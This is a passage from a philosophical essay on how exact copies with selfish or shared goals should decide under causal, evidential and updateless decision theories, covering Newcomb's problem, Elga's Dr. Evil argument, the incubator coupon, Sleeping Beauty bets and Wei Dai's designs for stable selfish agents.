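The case against giving is that keeping is better by 1 whatever the other copy does, so a copy's opinion about the other makes no difference to which choice is better. A copy that thinks the other will give with probability r expects 1 + 2r from keeping and 2r from giving. Two of Hofstadter's friends defected for this reason. Dorothy Denning observed that she would always do at least as well by defecting, and Sidney Nagel reasoned that "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does".

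A causal reasoner can be certain that the other copy will do whatever she does, conclude that both will keep, and regret it. But if the other copy's answer is already in a sealed envelope on her table, she gets 1 more by keeping, whichever answer it is. Two givers end up richer than two keepers because each giver's partner gave, and each giver would have been richer still if she had kept.

Not knowing her position doesn't help either, because giving leaves her 1 worse off whether she is in position 1 or position 2.

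This last point depends on her goal being indexical. Suppose instead that both copies care only about the copy in position 1, and that neither knows which copy it is. The deciding copy has a 1/2 chance of being in position 1, where giving makes the favoured copy lose 1, and a 1/2 chance of being in position 2, where giving makes the favoured copy gain 2. On average giving is better by 1/2, even if the deciding copy counts only the effects of its own act. Not knowing its position can thus lead a causal reasoner to give when the copies share a goal, but not when each cares about "me".

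Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) studied this kind of reasoning much more generally in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*. One of their examples is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. CDT normally recommends taking both boxes, since the choice cannot change what is in them. But if the predictor made its prediction by simulating the agent, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, then taking only the closed box gains $1,000,000 with probability 1/2 and loses $1,000 with probability 1/2, compared with taking both. The expected gain is $499,500. Cooper and colleagues prove that suitable self-locating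 beliefs can often make the policy that was best beforehand acceptable under CDT, provided that a slight change in the agent's policy does not abruptly change the behaviour of the predictor or of anyone else who resembles the agent.

Their model has a single utility function, so a simulated agent wants the same thing as the real one. Oesterheld notes that the argument about Newcomb's problem works only if the simulation still cares about the money that the real agent receives. Copies with self-directed goals do not care what the other copies receive, so uncertainty about which copy they are will not make CDT recommend the average to them. CDT is not a fringe view. In a survey by Bourget and Chalmers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes and about 20% favoured taking one.

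### Three ways to defend giving

An evidential reasoner expects 2 from giving and 1 from keeping, and denies that all four cells of the table are relevant. The causal argument compares 3 with 2 and 1 with 0, and each pair includes an outcome that linked copies cannot reach. In Oesterheld's version, each of twenty participants can either cooperate, which raises everyone else's payoff by $2, or defect, which raises its own by $5. Whatever the others do, a participant gets $5 more by defecting, yet twenty exact copies get $38 each if they all cooperate and $5 each if they all defect. If the copies decide deterministically, no possible world contains two of them that choose differently in the same situation, and Oesterheld concludes that each should cooperate.

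This defence depends on the copy not knowing too much about the others. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting such games tells a participant that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. The participant's own choice then gives hardly any further evidence about what the others will do, so a participant who follows EDT defects. If the postal worker tells everyone similar things, almost everyone defects, which makes the predictions true. A participant who follows EDT would also defect if told that all the others will cooperate.

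Under UDT, the participant would ignore the postal worker, because "cooperate whatever anyone predicts" was the better policy before the prediction arrived. UDT also recommends giving in the two-way gift, because both copies do better if both give than if both keep. Even a purely selfish causal reasoner would endorse a policy of cooperating if she could adopt it before the copies were made. Oesterheld imagines someone who learns that she will be copied tonight and will play the donation game against her copies tomorrow, at a thousand times the usual stakes. She doesn't care about the copies and can't influence them once they exist. But if she can commit herself to cooperating before they are made, they will all inherit the commitment, and she will get $38,000 instead of $5,000.

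She has to make this commitment before she is copied. If she wakes up as one of the copies without having made it, she can no longer affect what the others do, so under CDT she defects. An agent that follows UDT does what it would have committed itself to, even if it never had the chance to commit.

It is less clear that selfish copies should follow the plan that was best beforehand. *Imperfect-Recall Games* distinguishes between the gain a player expects from its current situation onwards and the gain in expected utility calculated before the game. The paper uses the second for AI agents and teams, but grants that the first may suit human agents who care about how their actions affect their current selves. Selfish copies are more like those humans than like a team. One of Armstrong's principles lets an agent commit itself to a future decision, except when its future copies have different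 preferences from its own. Selfish copies have different preferences from one another, so he excludes them from this principle and needs another argument for them.

For selfish copies, Armstrong relies on a further principle that two situations call for the same decisions if they have the same set-up, the same possible linked decisions and the same utilities for every agent under each linked decision. In the two-way gift, two selfish copies each get a utility of 2 if both give and 1 if both keep. Two copies that both care about the average payoff get the same utilities. The second pair should plainly give, so by the principle the first pair should too. This argument uses no self-locating credences. Armstrong expects causal reasoners to object that the word "linked" covertly brings in evidential reasoning. He answers that any agent, including one that follows CDT, would want others to obey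 the principle, and that selfish agents could regard it as a deal that benefits them all.

Armstrong defines a linking as any restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. Suppose both copies believe that they will decide alike. Each compares 2 for giving with 1 for keeping, so both give, and the belief is true. If both instead believe that they will decide differently, each compares 0 for giving with 3 for keeping, so both keep, and the belief is false. In Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, an agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises its expected utility given the linking. The agent uses only the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds, not credences about which copy it is.

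The belief that leads to giving is not the only self-confirming one. Armstrong observes that a causal reasoner can also be said to accept a self-confirming linking, which is that the other agent will maximise its utility as if the two decisions were independent. If both copies believe this, both keep, and each is right about the other. Believing that they will decide alike is better because it leads to 2 instead of 1, but a causal reasoner doesn't think this is a reason to believe it. She can admit that she should have committed herself in time and still insist that a copy without a commitment should keep. The result about the average therefore applies to copies that follow EDT, UDT or Armstrong's theory, or that committed themselves before they separated.

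Armstrong's comparison of selfish copies with copies that care about the average also works only when a policy treats every position alike. In the one-way transfer, where keeping leads to (1, 0), copies that care about the average value keeping at 1/2 in both positions, while selfish copies value it at 1 in one position and 0 in the other, so the utilities no longer match. To weigh the two positions, a copy needs credences about which one it occupies.

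### Should the credences be equal?

Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, gave the best-known argument that copies who can't tell which one they are should give each possibility equal credence. Dr. Evil is on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when a group of philosophers sends him a message. They have made a duplicate of him in a replica of his base, with exactly the same experiences, and the duplicate is reading the same message. They will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. According to Elga, Dr. Evil should now think it just as likely that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil, and so should surrender. Elga applies the same reasoning to any two people in the same world whose states can't be told apart from the inside. He does not extend it to people in different possible worlds, so it gives us no reason to think that we are probably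 brains in vats.

He defends the principle with a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and duplicate him whatever the result. Let a be Al's credence, on waking, that he is Al and not the duplicate. Elga makes three claims about Al's credence in heads. It should still be 10%. It should remain 10% if Al learns that he is Al, because the toss had nothing to do with the duplication. And it should remain 10% if he learns only that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. By the first two claims, these two possibilities have credences 0.1a and 0.9(1 − a). The third claim then requires

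0.1a / [0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)] = 0.1,

which is true only if a = 1/2.

Elga supports the third claim, which is the controversial one, with a further case. The researchers now let only one of the two wake up, Al if the coin landed heads and the duplicate if it landed tails, and put the other into a coma. Whoever wakes up can know exactly what the third claim supposes. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would conclude that the coin had landed heads. But Al knew the night before that someone with these memories would wake up whichever way the coin landed. Elga infers that waking up gives the person no evidence about how it landed.

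If Al starts out 90% confident that he is Al, instead of having equal credences, "heads and Al" and "tails and duplicate" both have credence 0.09, so learning that one or the other is true raises his credence in heads from 10% to 50%. Elga thinks no such jump could be justified. Someone who gives his memories a little weight would think he should expect some jump, so the coma case will mainly convince people who already doubt that memories count for anything here.

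Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, raises a different objection, based on the distinction between risk, where we have good reason to assign a particular probability, and uncertainty, where we don't. A roulette player faces risk, but you face uncertainty if you wonder which of two indistinguishable people you are. We can represent an uncertain credence by a range of probabilities, and symmetry between the two people requires only that both have the same range. That range could be 0.4 to 0.6, or even 0 to 1.

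Weatherson replies to the coma case that new evidence can turn a risk into an uncertainty. Jane knows that Mack rolls a die to decide which of six horses to bet on, and she knows nothing about the horses. Her credence that the die landed on 2 is one in six. Then she hears that Mack has won. Now the die landed on 2 only if horse 2 won, and she has no definite probability for horse 2 winning. In the same way, a man who wakes in the coma case learns that the coin landed heads only if he is Al. Weatherson thinks that having no reason to raise or lower his credence in heads doesn't give the man a reason to keep it at exactly 10%.

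He also shows that with infinitely many duplicates, equal credences conflict with a standard rule for adding probabilities. This counts against the claim that Elga's principle always holds, but not against using it for a fixed, finite number of copies. His point about risk does apply to the finite case, and it fits the doubts about self-locating credences in *Against Self-Location*.

Whether the copies give can depend on how confident each is of being the original. Suppose the two-way gift has a third button. If both copies press it, the machine, which can tell the copies apart, lets the original keep its unit and makes the duplicate give, so the original gets 3 and the duplicate gets 0. If each copy has credence q that it is the original, the third button is worth 3q to each and giving is worth 2. When q is 0.5, the third button is worth 1.5, so both copies prefer to give. But if both trust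 their memories enough to be 90% confident of being the original, the third button is worth 2.7 and both press it. The total falls from 4 to 3, and the duplicate gets nothing, although it was as confident as the original.

The two copies still agree in this case because they have the same credences, but their compromise has weights of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.5 and 0.5. Selfish copies that share any set of credences will agree on a policy without bargaining, but the compromise is impartial only if each copy thinks it is equally likely to be any of them.

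Agreement could fail if the original and the duplicate should have different credences. Weatherson mentions Timothy Williamson's theory that a person's evidence depends on what he knows. On that theory, the original's evidence might include the fact that he is the original, while the duplicate, who feels just the same, would lack that evidence. The original might then be right to favour the third button while the duplicate was right to be unsure about it. Exact copies could hardly follow advice to hold different credences, though, since whatever makes one confident will make the other just as confident.

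Giving is better whenever q is below two thirds, so copies that use Weatherson's ranges can leave the exact value of q open as long as the possible values are all below or all above two thirds. If q lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the third button is worth between 1.2 and 1.8, and giving is better throughout the range. If q may be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, the third button is worth between 0.6 and 2.4, and the copies need some further rule before they can choose.

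A larger difficulty is that the agent before copying need not weigh the two positions as the copies do. An egoist may expect to continue as the original and regard the duplicate as a stranger, so before the copying it values the third button at 3 and giving at 2. It will bind both copies to the third button if it can. If the copies accept Elga's principle, each will then wake up expecting 1.5 when it could have had 2.

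## What if the number of copies is not fixed?

If every outcome has N copies, the total of their utilities is N times the average, so adding and averaging rank policies in the same order. If the number of copies varies between outcomes, the two rules can disagree, because adding gives a world with two copies twice as much weight, relative to a world with one, as averaging does.

### The incubator case

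The standard example is the incubator, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one person, and on tails it creates two identical people in separate, identical rooms. Nobody learns how the coin landed. In the version Armstrong uses, each person may pay x for a coupon that pays 1 if the coin landed tails. Utility is proportional to money, and because the people decide alike, either everyone buys or no one does.

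If everyone buys, one person loses x on heads and two people gain 1 − x each on tails. The expected total is

½(−x) + ½·2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x,

so an agent who adds should buy at any price below 2/3. The expected average is

½(−x) + ½(1 − x) = 0.5 − x,

so an agent who averages should buy only below 1/2.

At a price of 0.60, the rules give different results. Suppose the machine runs 100 times and the coin lands tails in half of them. Then 50 people lose 0.60 each and 100 people gain 0.40 each, so the buyers gain 10 in total. But averaging within each run and then across runs gives a loss of 0.10, because a run with one loser counts as much as a run with two winners.

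An agent that cares only about paperclips has to add across copies rather than average, since two winning buyers can pay for twice as many paperclips as one. Agents that care about the welfare of all copies could either add or average. Armstrong suggests a case in which averaging seems natural. A mind that runs on several computers, all running exactly the same program, is about to eat a chocolate bar and then stub its toe. It could pay for extra computers during the chocolate and run fewer during the pain, but it would never notice the difference. Anyone who thinks it shouldn't pay for this is averaging the copies' welfare.

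Averaging has the awkward consequence, however, that the highest acceptable price can depend on how many people the coupon doesn't affect. Suppose the buyers average over everyone alive, including k such outsiders. According to Armstrong, buying then changes the average by 2(1 − x)/(2 + k) on tails and by −x/(1 + k) on heads. The highest acceptable price is 1/2 with no outsiders, 4/7 with one and about 0.65 with ten, and it approaches 2/3 as the number grows.

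### What should a selfish buyer pay?

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, argued that a selfish buyer should pay at most 1/2, even though she cares about neither the total nor the average as such. If she buys, she gets −x on heads and 1 − x on tails, the same utilities as someone who cares about the average. By his principle, situations with the same set-up, linked decisions and utilities should be decided the same way, so the selfish buyer should act like the averager.

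In the comments, a reader called Manfred proposed a counterexample that rearranges the worlds. Suppose the machine tosses two coins and creates one person if they land heads-heads, nobody if they land heads-tails, and one person if the first coin lands tails. A buyer still loses x if the first coin landed heads and gains 1 − x if it landed tails. But the expected average is now ¼(−x) + ½(1 − x), which is positive for any price below 2/3. Armstrong responded by restricting the principle to comparisons between situations whose possible worlds contain the same numbers of people. This removes the counterexample, but it is hard to see why a selfish buyer should care whether the other possible winner shares her world or lives in a different one.

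Wei Dai's objection uses a fixed population. Researchers toss a coin, then tell 99 people the result and one other person the opposite. You hear "heads". A ticket that pays 1 on heads seems worth up to 0.99. But if you average over the people you might be, meaning everyone who heard "heads", your expected gain at price x is ½(1 − x) + ½(−x), so you will pay no more than 0.50. Armstrong answered that averaging over all 100 people gives 0.99, as it should. Wei Dai replied that in the argument for 1/2, a selfish agent averages only over the people she might be. Such an agent would change her betting odds only if her evidence ruled out some world altogether.

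Two other LessWrong contributors, Beluga and lackofcheese, argued that the selfish price is 2/3. Beluga imagined that each of the two rooms contains a gnome before the coin is tossed, and that after heads the machine puts its one person in a room chosen at random. A gnome that sees a person appear adopts that person's goal and offers advice. Someone is certain to appear in its room after tails, but after heads the chance is only 1/2. By ordinary Bayesian reasoning, a gnome that sees someone should therefore have a credence of 2/3 in tails and advise paying up to 2/3. The gnome has the same goal and knowledge as the person, so it's unclear why the person should ignore its advice.

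Armstrong objected that the result depends on the number of gnomes. If the machine created a gnome with each person, every gnome would see someone and would learn nothing about the coin from that. Beluga replied that such gnomes would only face the same puzzle as the people, whereas the original gnomes are useful because they exist however the coin lands.

Lackofcheese showed that the argument doesn't need gnomes. Call the two people in the tails world Jack and Roger, and suppose that after heads the machine creates one or the other with equal probability. If Jack buys, he loses x with probability 1/4 and gains 1 − x with probability 1/2. In the remaining quarter of cases only Roger exists, and Jack, being selfish, doesn't care what happens to him. Buying is therefore worth

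¼(−x) + ¼(0) + ½(1 − x) = 0.5 − 0.75x

to Jack, which is positive below 2/3.

### Two kinds of selfishness

Armstrong came to accept that both arguments are correct, but for agents with different values. His paper distinguishes physical selfishness, which follows the continuity of a body, from psychological selfishness, which follows the continuity of a mind. The table gives the value of buying under each kind of selfishness, from Jack's point of view.

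| World | Probability | Total | Average | Physically selfish Jack | Psychologically selfish Jack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Jack exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Roger exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected value | | 1 − 1.5x | 0.5 − x | 0.5 − 0.75x | 0.5 − x |
| Highest price | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

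The two selfish agents differ only about the world in which Roger exists alone. A physically selfish Jack doesn't care what happens there. A psychologically selfish Jack thinks that if the only person in the world has exactly his mind, that person's losses are as bad as his own. He would also happily step into a teleporter that destroys him and builds an identical person elsewhere, which a physically selfish Jack might refuse. We can't use the notation u(w, i) to decide who is right, because Jack has no position in a world that contains only Roger.

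Armstrong concludes that it is pointless to ask which of the two agents is really selfish. We learned the word "selfish" in a world where each person has a single line of future selves, and the two agents always want the same things in such a world. Both are consistent extensions of ordinary selfishness. One reader objected that agreement about familiar cases doesn't show that every extension is equally good. People who have only seen sparrows, crows and pigeons may disagree about whether a penguin is a bird, but there may still be a best answer.

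Lackofcheese argued that the buyer who will pay at most 1/2 is incoherent. This buyer knows he is either Jack or Roger. If he learns he is Jack, he can rule out the world in which only Roger exists. That leaves heads with probability 1/4 and tails with probability 1/2, so tails is twice as likely and he would pay up to 2/3. The same holds if he learns he is Roger. So he turns down the coupon at 0.55 even though he knows he would want it at that price whichever name turned out to be his.

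Armstrong replied that this buyer has mixed up two sets of values. Before learning his name, he counts the loss after heads in full, no matter who exists, but after learning it, he ignores the world that contains only the other man. A psychologically selfish agent would keep counting that world. Armstrong also pointed out that the decisions remain linked. If Jack buys on learning his name, Roger would have bought on learning his. Jack therefore has to count the loss that Roger would have made alone, so buying is still worth 0.5 − x to him and his price stays at 1/2.

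This reply makes the lower price consistent but shows how unusual the values behind it are. Jack knows that he exists, and he refuses a coupon at 0.55 because of a loss that only Roger could have suffered. Anyone who finds this absurd probably has physically selfish values and should pay up to 2/3 for the coupon.

### Counting the same copy twice

We can also get both prices from self-locating credences. A person in one of the rooms might treat the three possible people, one after heads and two after tails, as equally likely to be her, which makes her credence in tails 2/3. This reasoning follows the self-indication assumption, and people who accept it are called thirders because they give heads a credence of 1/3. Halfers keep their credence in heads at 1/2 and split the other 1/2 equally between the two people in the tails world, in line with the self-sampling assumption.

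To find a price, we also need to know whether the buyer counts only her own purchase or everyone's.

| Credence in tails | Purchases that count | Expected value of buying | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Only her own | 1/2 − x | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | Everyone's | 1 − 3x/2 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | Only her own | 2/3 − x | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | Everyone's | 4/3 − 5x/3 | 4/5 |

We therefore can't tell from a price of 2/3 whether the buyer is a halfer or a thirder. As Armstrong notes, a halfer who follows EDT generally acts like a thirder who follows CDT. Similarly, the absent-minded driver's plan was acceptable under two different pairings of beliefs and decision theory. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows that thirders who follow CDT always maximise their overall expected payout in a class of "additive" problems, which includes the usual betting arguments, while halfers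 who follow CDT sometimes don't.

The price of 4/5 is the troubling one. At a price of 0.75, a thirder who follows EDT and adds everyone's winnings expects a total gain of about 0.08, but from the prior standpoint the same policy loses 0.125 in expectation. The results differ because she counts the second person in the tails world twice, once when she raises her credence in tails and again when she doubles the winnings there.

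This can happen even if nobody is created or copied. Suppose 1,000 people who care about the group's total winnings are waiting in separate rooms, and the researchers offer the coupon to one of them after heads and to two after tails. Anyone who gets an offer should have a credence of 2/3 in tails, since tails doubles the chance of an offer. But if she also doubles the winnings on tails to count both buyers, she will pay up to 4/5, although the group does best if buyers pay no more than 2/3. A purely selfish buyer avoids this mistake because she counts only her own purchase. Copies with indexical goals are at risk of making it if they add up the payoffs of everyone they might be.

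Double counting can also lead to a guaranteed loss, as in an example from the philosopher Briggs. On Sunday, Sleeping Beauty can accept a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, for an expected gain of $1.50. She then wakes once if the coin lands heads, or twice if it lands tails, with no memory of the first waking. Each time she wakes, she can accept a second bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. If she is a thirder who follows EDT, she values this second bet at ⅓(−19) + ⅔(12), or about $1.67, when she wakes. If she accepts every bet, she loses $2 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

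DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, argues that this doesn't discredit her credences. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will see that the two bets together lose money and commit to taking only the first. If she can't, then when she wakes she has only the second bet to decide on, and she thinks tails is more likely. The combined loss doesn't show that accepting the second bet is a mistake at that point. DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to decide then as she would have on Sunday.

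He also thinks it would be strange to choose credences to produce good betting behaviour. The combination with EDT causes trouble only if Beauty cares about her other self's winnings. If we changed her credence to avoid the trouble, what she should believe about the coin would depend on her decision theory and on how altruistic she was.

Refusing to update does not always help either. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2015) constructs a set of bets that guarantees a loss for both halfers and thirders who follow EDT. The result relies on the agent's act being evidence about what she does when her information is different but symmetric.

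DiGiovanni adds a case especially relevant to selfish agents. Ten people sit in separate cubicles. If a fair coin lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Everyone with a red jacket may accept a deal that pays, say, $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails. A selfish person who doesn't update on having a red jacket thinks the deal is worth ½(5) − ½(1) = $2. But before the toss, the policy of accepting has an expected value of ½(1/10)(5) − ½(1) = −$0.25 for each person. If she updates on having the jacket, her credence in heads falls to 1/11 and she rightly declines.

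In the discussion of the post, Wei Dai observed that agents who can modify themselves will tend to stop updating and give up indexical values, so most agents will eventually descend from ones that did. He found it odd that a correct way of forming beliefs should be so rare. DiGiovanni answered that those agents have predecessors who bound them, while he does not. Nobody who could have bound the people in the incubator existed before the toss either, so his defence is strongest there. Even so, a group that cares about its total winnings will lose money on average if everyone pays 0.75.

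### When the act decides how many copies exist

The number of people depends on a coin toss in the incubator, but on the agent's choice in *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, a LessWrong post by pallas. A woman sits at a computer with two buttons, "sim" and "not sim". If she presses "sim", the computer simulates 1,000 exact copies of her, each of whom seems to face the same choice, although their buttons create no further copies. The original gets 1 for pressing "sim" and 0.9 for pressing "not sim". A simulated copy gets 0.2 for "sim" and 0.1 for "not sim". They are all egoists, they all make the same choice, and none of them knows whether she is the original.

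A causal reasoner presses "sim" whatever her credence that she is the original, because it pays 0.1 more whether she is the original or a copy. If the copies' payoffs were reversed, so that they did better by pressing "not sim", she would want to press "sim" only if she was probably the original, and that would depend on how likely she was to press it. A thirder would be indifferent between the buttons if her probability of pressing "sim" was 1/1,000, and a halfer if it was about 1/2.

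With the payoffs as pallas gives them, an evidential reasoner presses "not sim". If she presses "sim", there are 1,001 people she might be, and she expects

[1 + 1,000(0.2)] / 1,001 = 201/1,001,

or about 0.2. If she presses "not sim", she can be sure that she is the original and will get 0.9. The rule of averaging over everyone who exists gives the same numbers and so the same advice.

One reader of the post, who assumed that identity follows the body, thought the woman should press "sim" anyway. Pressing it lowers her expected payoff only by making her unsure whether she is the original, and it leaves no one who presses it worse off. The reader compared this to erasing everyone's evidence for global warming, which would lower their expectation of a catastrophe without making one less likely. On this view, refusing to press it only protects her good news about her own payoff. Lewis objected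 that EDT recommends managing the news and "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree, but deny that his example, Newcomb's problem, supports the objection, since some rivals of EDT give the same advice there. DiGiovanni agrees that managing news about one's position is counterintuitive, but thinks it is no worse than other results that defenders of EDT already accept.

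Another reader defended refusal by pointing out that the argument for "sim" resembles the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, people who take only the closed box tend to leave with more money than people who take both, but here an original who refuses leaves with 0.9, while an original who presses "sim" leaves with 1. Refusing looks better only if we compare the original with the average person in a world full of copies.

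With a fixed number of copies, a policy that is better for every copy always has a higher average. The button example shows that this can fail when the number varies. If everyone presses "sim", the original gains 0.1 and 1,000 further people exist with 0.2 each. As long as a life with 0.2 is no worse than never existing, nobody is worse off, yet the average falls by about 0.7 because the new people have less than the original. Maximizing the average can therefore mean choosing a policy that is worse for some people and better for no one, which is a serious defect in a compromise between selfish parties.

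UDT's advice depends on what the woman cares about at the prior standpoint. If she is physically selfish and knows she will be the original, "sim" gives her 1 instead of 0.9. If she thinks a simulated copy would be just as much a continuation of her as the original, and averages over her continuations, she will want everyone to press "not sim".

An agent who adds presses "sim", since the total is 201 with the copies and 0.9 without them. But this choice depends on where we set the zero of the utility scale. If we subtract 0.5 from every payoff, the original gets 0.5 or 0.4 and the copies get −0.3 or −0.4. Pressing "sim" is still 0.1 better in every position, and an agent who averages still prefers to refuse by the same margin. But the total is now −299.5 for "sim" and 0.4 for "not sim", so the agent who adds refuses as well. Such a shift makes no difference when the number of copies is fixed,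 or in the incubator, where buying a coupon doesn't affect how many people there are. When an act does affect the number, copies that want to add their utilities must first agree on which payoff is as good as not existing.

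## Does a copy have reason to compromise once it knows its position?

Before the copying, the egoist in the transfer case wants the chooser to give, but a copy that knows it is the chooser wants to keep. The table assumes that the egoist thinks it is equally likely to end up in either position.

| Who is judging | Value of keeping | Value of giving | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The egoist before copying | ½(1) + ½(0) = 0.5 | ½(0) + ½(2) = 1 | Give |
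| The informed chooser | 1 | 0 | Keep |
| The informed recipient | 0 | 2 | Give |

New information often changes what people prefer to do, usually harmlessly. A traveller who plans to take an umbrella may leave it at home when she hears that the day will be dry. Her earlier self would approve, because what she does on a dry day doesn't affect how wet she would have got on a rainy one. In the transfer case, however, what the copy does as the chooser determines what the recipient gets. When the copy learns that it is the chooser, it stops counting the recipient's payoff, which it still controls. It therefore does worse by half a unit, judged by the egoist's original standard.

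We can describe the reversal as a change of goal or as a change of belief. On the first description, the egoist cared about both of its successors and the chooser cares about only one. On the second, the goal was always "that I be well off", and the copy has learned who "I" is, so the function u(w, i) stays the same while the copy's credence that it is in position 1 rises from ½ to 1. Both descriptions lead to the numbers in the table, but some philosophers judge the two kinds of change quite differently.

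### Binding the copies or changing their goals

An egoist who foresees the reversal has a reason to prevent it. It should accept any device that makes the chooser give, provided that using the device takes less than half a unit from each copy. The device could be a machine that makes the transfer automatically, or a change in what the copies want. In the comments on *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai concluded that the egoist would want to turn itself into another kind of agent.

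Changing the copies' goals has an advantage over binding their acts, because the egoist may not foresee every offer. Suppose the egoist binds the chooser to give whenever it can, and the gift turns out to be worth only half a unit to the recipient. From the prior standpoint, giving is worth 0.25 and keeping is worth 0.5, so the egoist has bound its copies to the wrong act. Copies that valued each other's welfare as much as their own would give in the original case and keep in this one. Wei Dai made a similar point in the discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, saying that an agent may not want to commit to a particular policy if its future self will have more computing power, and that this is a reason to give up indexical goals instead.

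Armstrong has applied this reasoning to a CDT agent who cares about all her future selves but not about any other copies. Before she is duplicated, both duplicates are her future selves, so she wants them to help each other. Afterwards, neither is a future self of the other, so they are rivals, and neither gives in the two-way gift. To protect what she cares about now, she would have to give her successors selfish goals that differ from her own. Armstrong considers this combination of goals and decision theory inferior by its own standard. She could avoid the problem by committing herself before the duplication, following UDT, or valuing all copies equally.

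Stability is an easy test to pass, however. Armstrong mentions an agent that regards itself at any other moment as a stranger whose welfare doesn't matter. It would soon die but would have no reason to change its goals.

### Three designs for a selfish agent

In his post, Wei Dai asks how anyone could build a selfish agent and whether such an agent would change its own goals. He calls a design reflectively consistent if the agent, judging by its own standards, would not want to modify itself.

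In the first design, the agent's utility depends on what it perceives. An example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts its inputs and chooses actions for the reward it expects to receive. The second design is the egoist that writes a fixed description of itself into its goal, and the third is the agent whose concern narrows with each observation.

Wei Dai tests the designs with a thought experiment called the counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of ½($10,000) − ½($100) = $4,950. Once you have seen tails, paying costs you $100 and gains you nothing.

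An agent of the first design refuses to pay because it now gives tails a probability of 1. An agent of the third design refuses because it no longer cares about anyone in the world where the coin landed heads. Both would have changed themselves before the toss if they could, so neither design is reflectively consistent. (Several readers doubted that the problem makes sense for AIXI itself, which can't represent copies of itself, so Wei Dai restated his argument for a simplified version that considers only two possible environments.)

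In the transfer case, the designs lead to the following choices.

| What the agent's goal is about | Before copying | On seeing "Room 1" | Would it change itself beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own future perceptions | Give | Keep | Yes |
| A fixed description that fits only the copy in Room 1 | Keep | Keep | No |
| A fixed description that fits both copies | Give | Give | No |
| Everyone who has made the same observations | Give | Keep | Yes |

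A fixed description makes the goal stable, but it doesn't ensure a compromise. Caring only about whoever occupies Room 1 is as stable a goal as caring about both copies. The instability of indexical goals is therefore a reason for an agent to fix what it cares about, but we need a further argument to show that it should care about the other copy.

Wei Dai also doubts that the second design applies to humans, since nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. He suggests that we might be agents of the first or third kind, or that we might have started that way and later turned ourselves into the second kind.

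### Freezing or rewinding

Suppose an agent of the third kind notices that its goals keep narrowing. According to Wei Dai, an artificial agent of this design would freeze its present goals into a fixed utility function, because it judges every change by the goals it has now. Humans judge themselves by philosophical reflection, and might decide that the narrowing was a mistake and rewind their goals to an earlier state. If they rewound to before their first observation, they would no longer be selfish.

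An agent's choice can depend on how far back it rewinds its goals. Suppose someone copies an agent on Monday, producing A and B, and copies A on Tuesday, producing A1 and A2. On Wednesday, A1 can keep 1 unit, give 2 units to A2, or give 3 units to B. If A1 freezes its goals as they are on Wednesday, it keeps the unit. If it rewinds them to Monday night, when A knew it was not B, it cares about A1 and A2 and gives 2 units to A2. If it rewinds them to before the first copying, it cares about all three and gives 3 units to B. Each set of goals is stable once A1 adopts it.

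A1 loses 1 unit by its Wednesday goals if it rewinds at all, so it would need a reason to rewind that doesn't come from those goals, such as evidence that they rest on an error. One reader of Wei Dai's post wondered whether people have selfish values, or only a tacit, false belief that other people's experiences are less real than their own. If they only have the false belief, rewinding would correct a mistake. But the reader suspected that even detailed findings about the brain couldn't settle which is true without a moral judgement about what counts as a person's values.

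Wei Dai returned to the problem in 2024, in the discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. He imagined someone who isn't yet sure about UDT and resolves that, if he ever accepts it, he will follow the policy that is best from today's standpoint. If he later accepts UDT, he may think that his 15-year-old self would have made the same resolution from an even earlier standpoint, had he known about UDT. He can treat his failure to do so as an accident and correct it by adopting that earlier standpoint. He has no obvious reason to stop at one standpoint rather than the other.

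DiGiovanni replied that there is nothing to correct, because a hypothetical predecessor's perspective isn't his own. Another reader asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to be able to set their goals permanently. This is a fair challenge to rewinding, but it also counts against freezing, because a person who freezes today's goals imposes them on a wiser successor.

In his original post, Wei Dai also mentioned the option of keeping the unstable decision theory because we value not having one that is too alien to us. He didn't choose between the options. In 2023 he put the instability of indexical goals first in a list of problems that work on UDT had exposed. He wrote that UDT "solves" it only by assuming that the agent has no such goals, whereas humans seem to have them. In 2024 he said his position was still essentially the same as in the post.

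### Are copies like one person at different times?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, is more confident that copies should compromise. She compares them to a person whose preferences change as a reward gets closer. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the subject, gives the example of people who value a reward in proportion to its size divided by the delay, so that $100 in one week is as good to them as $200 in two weeks.

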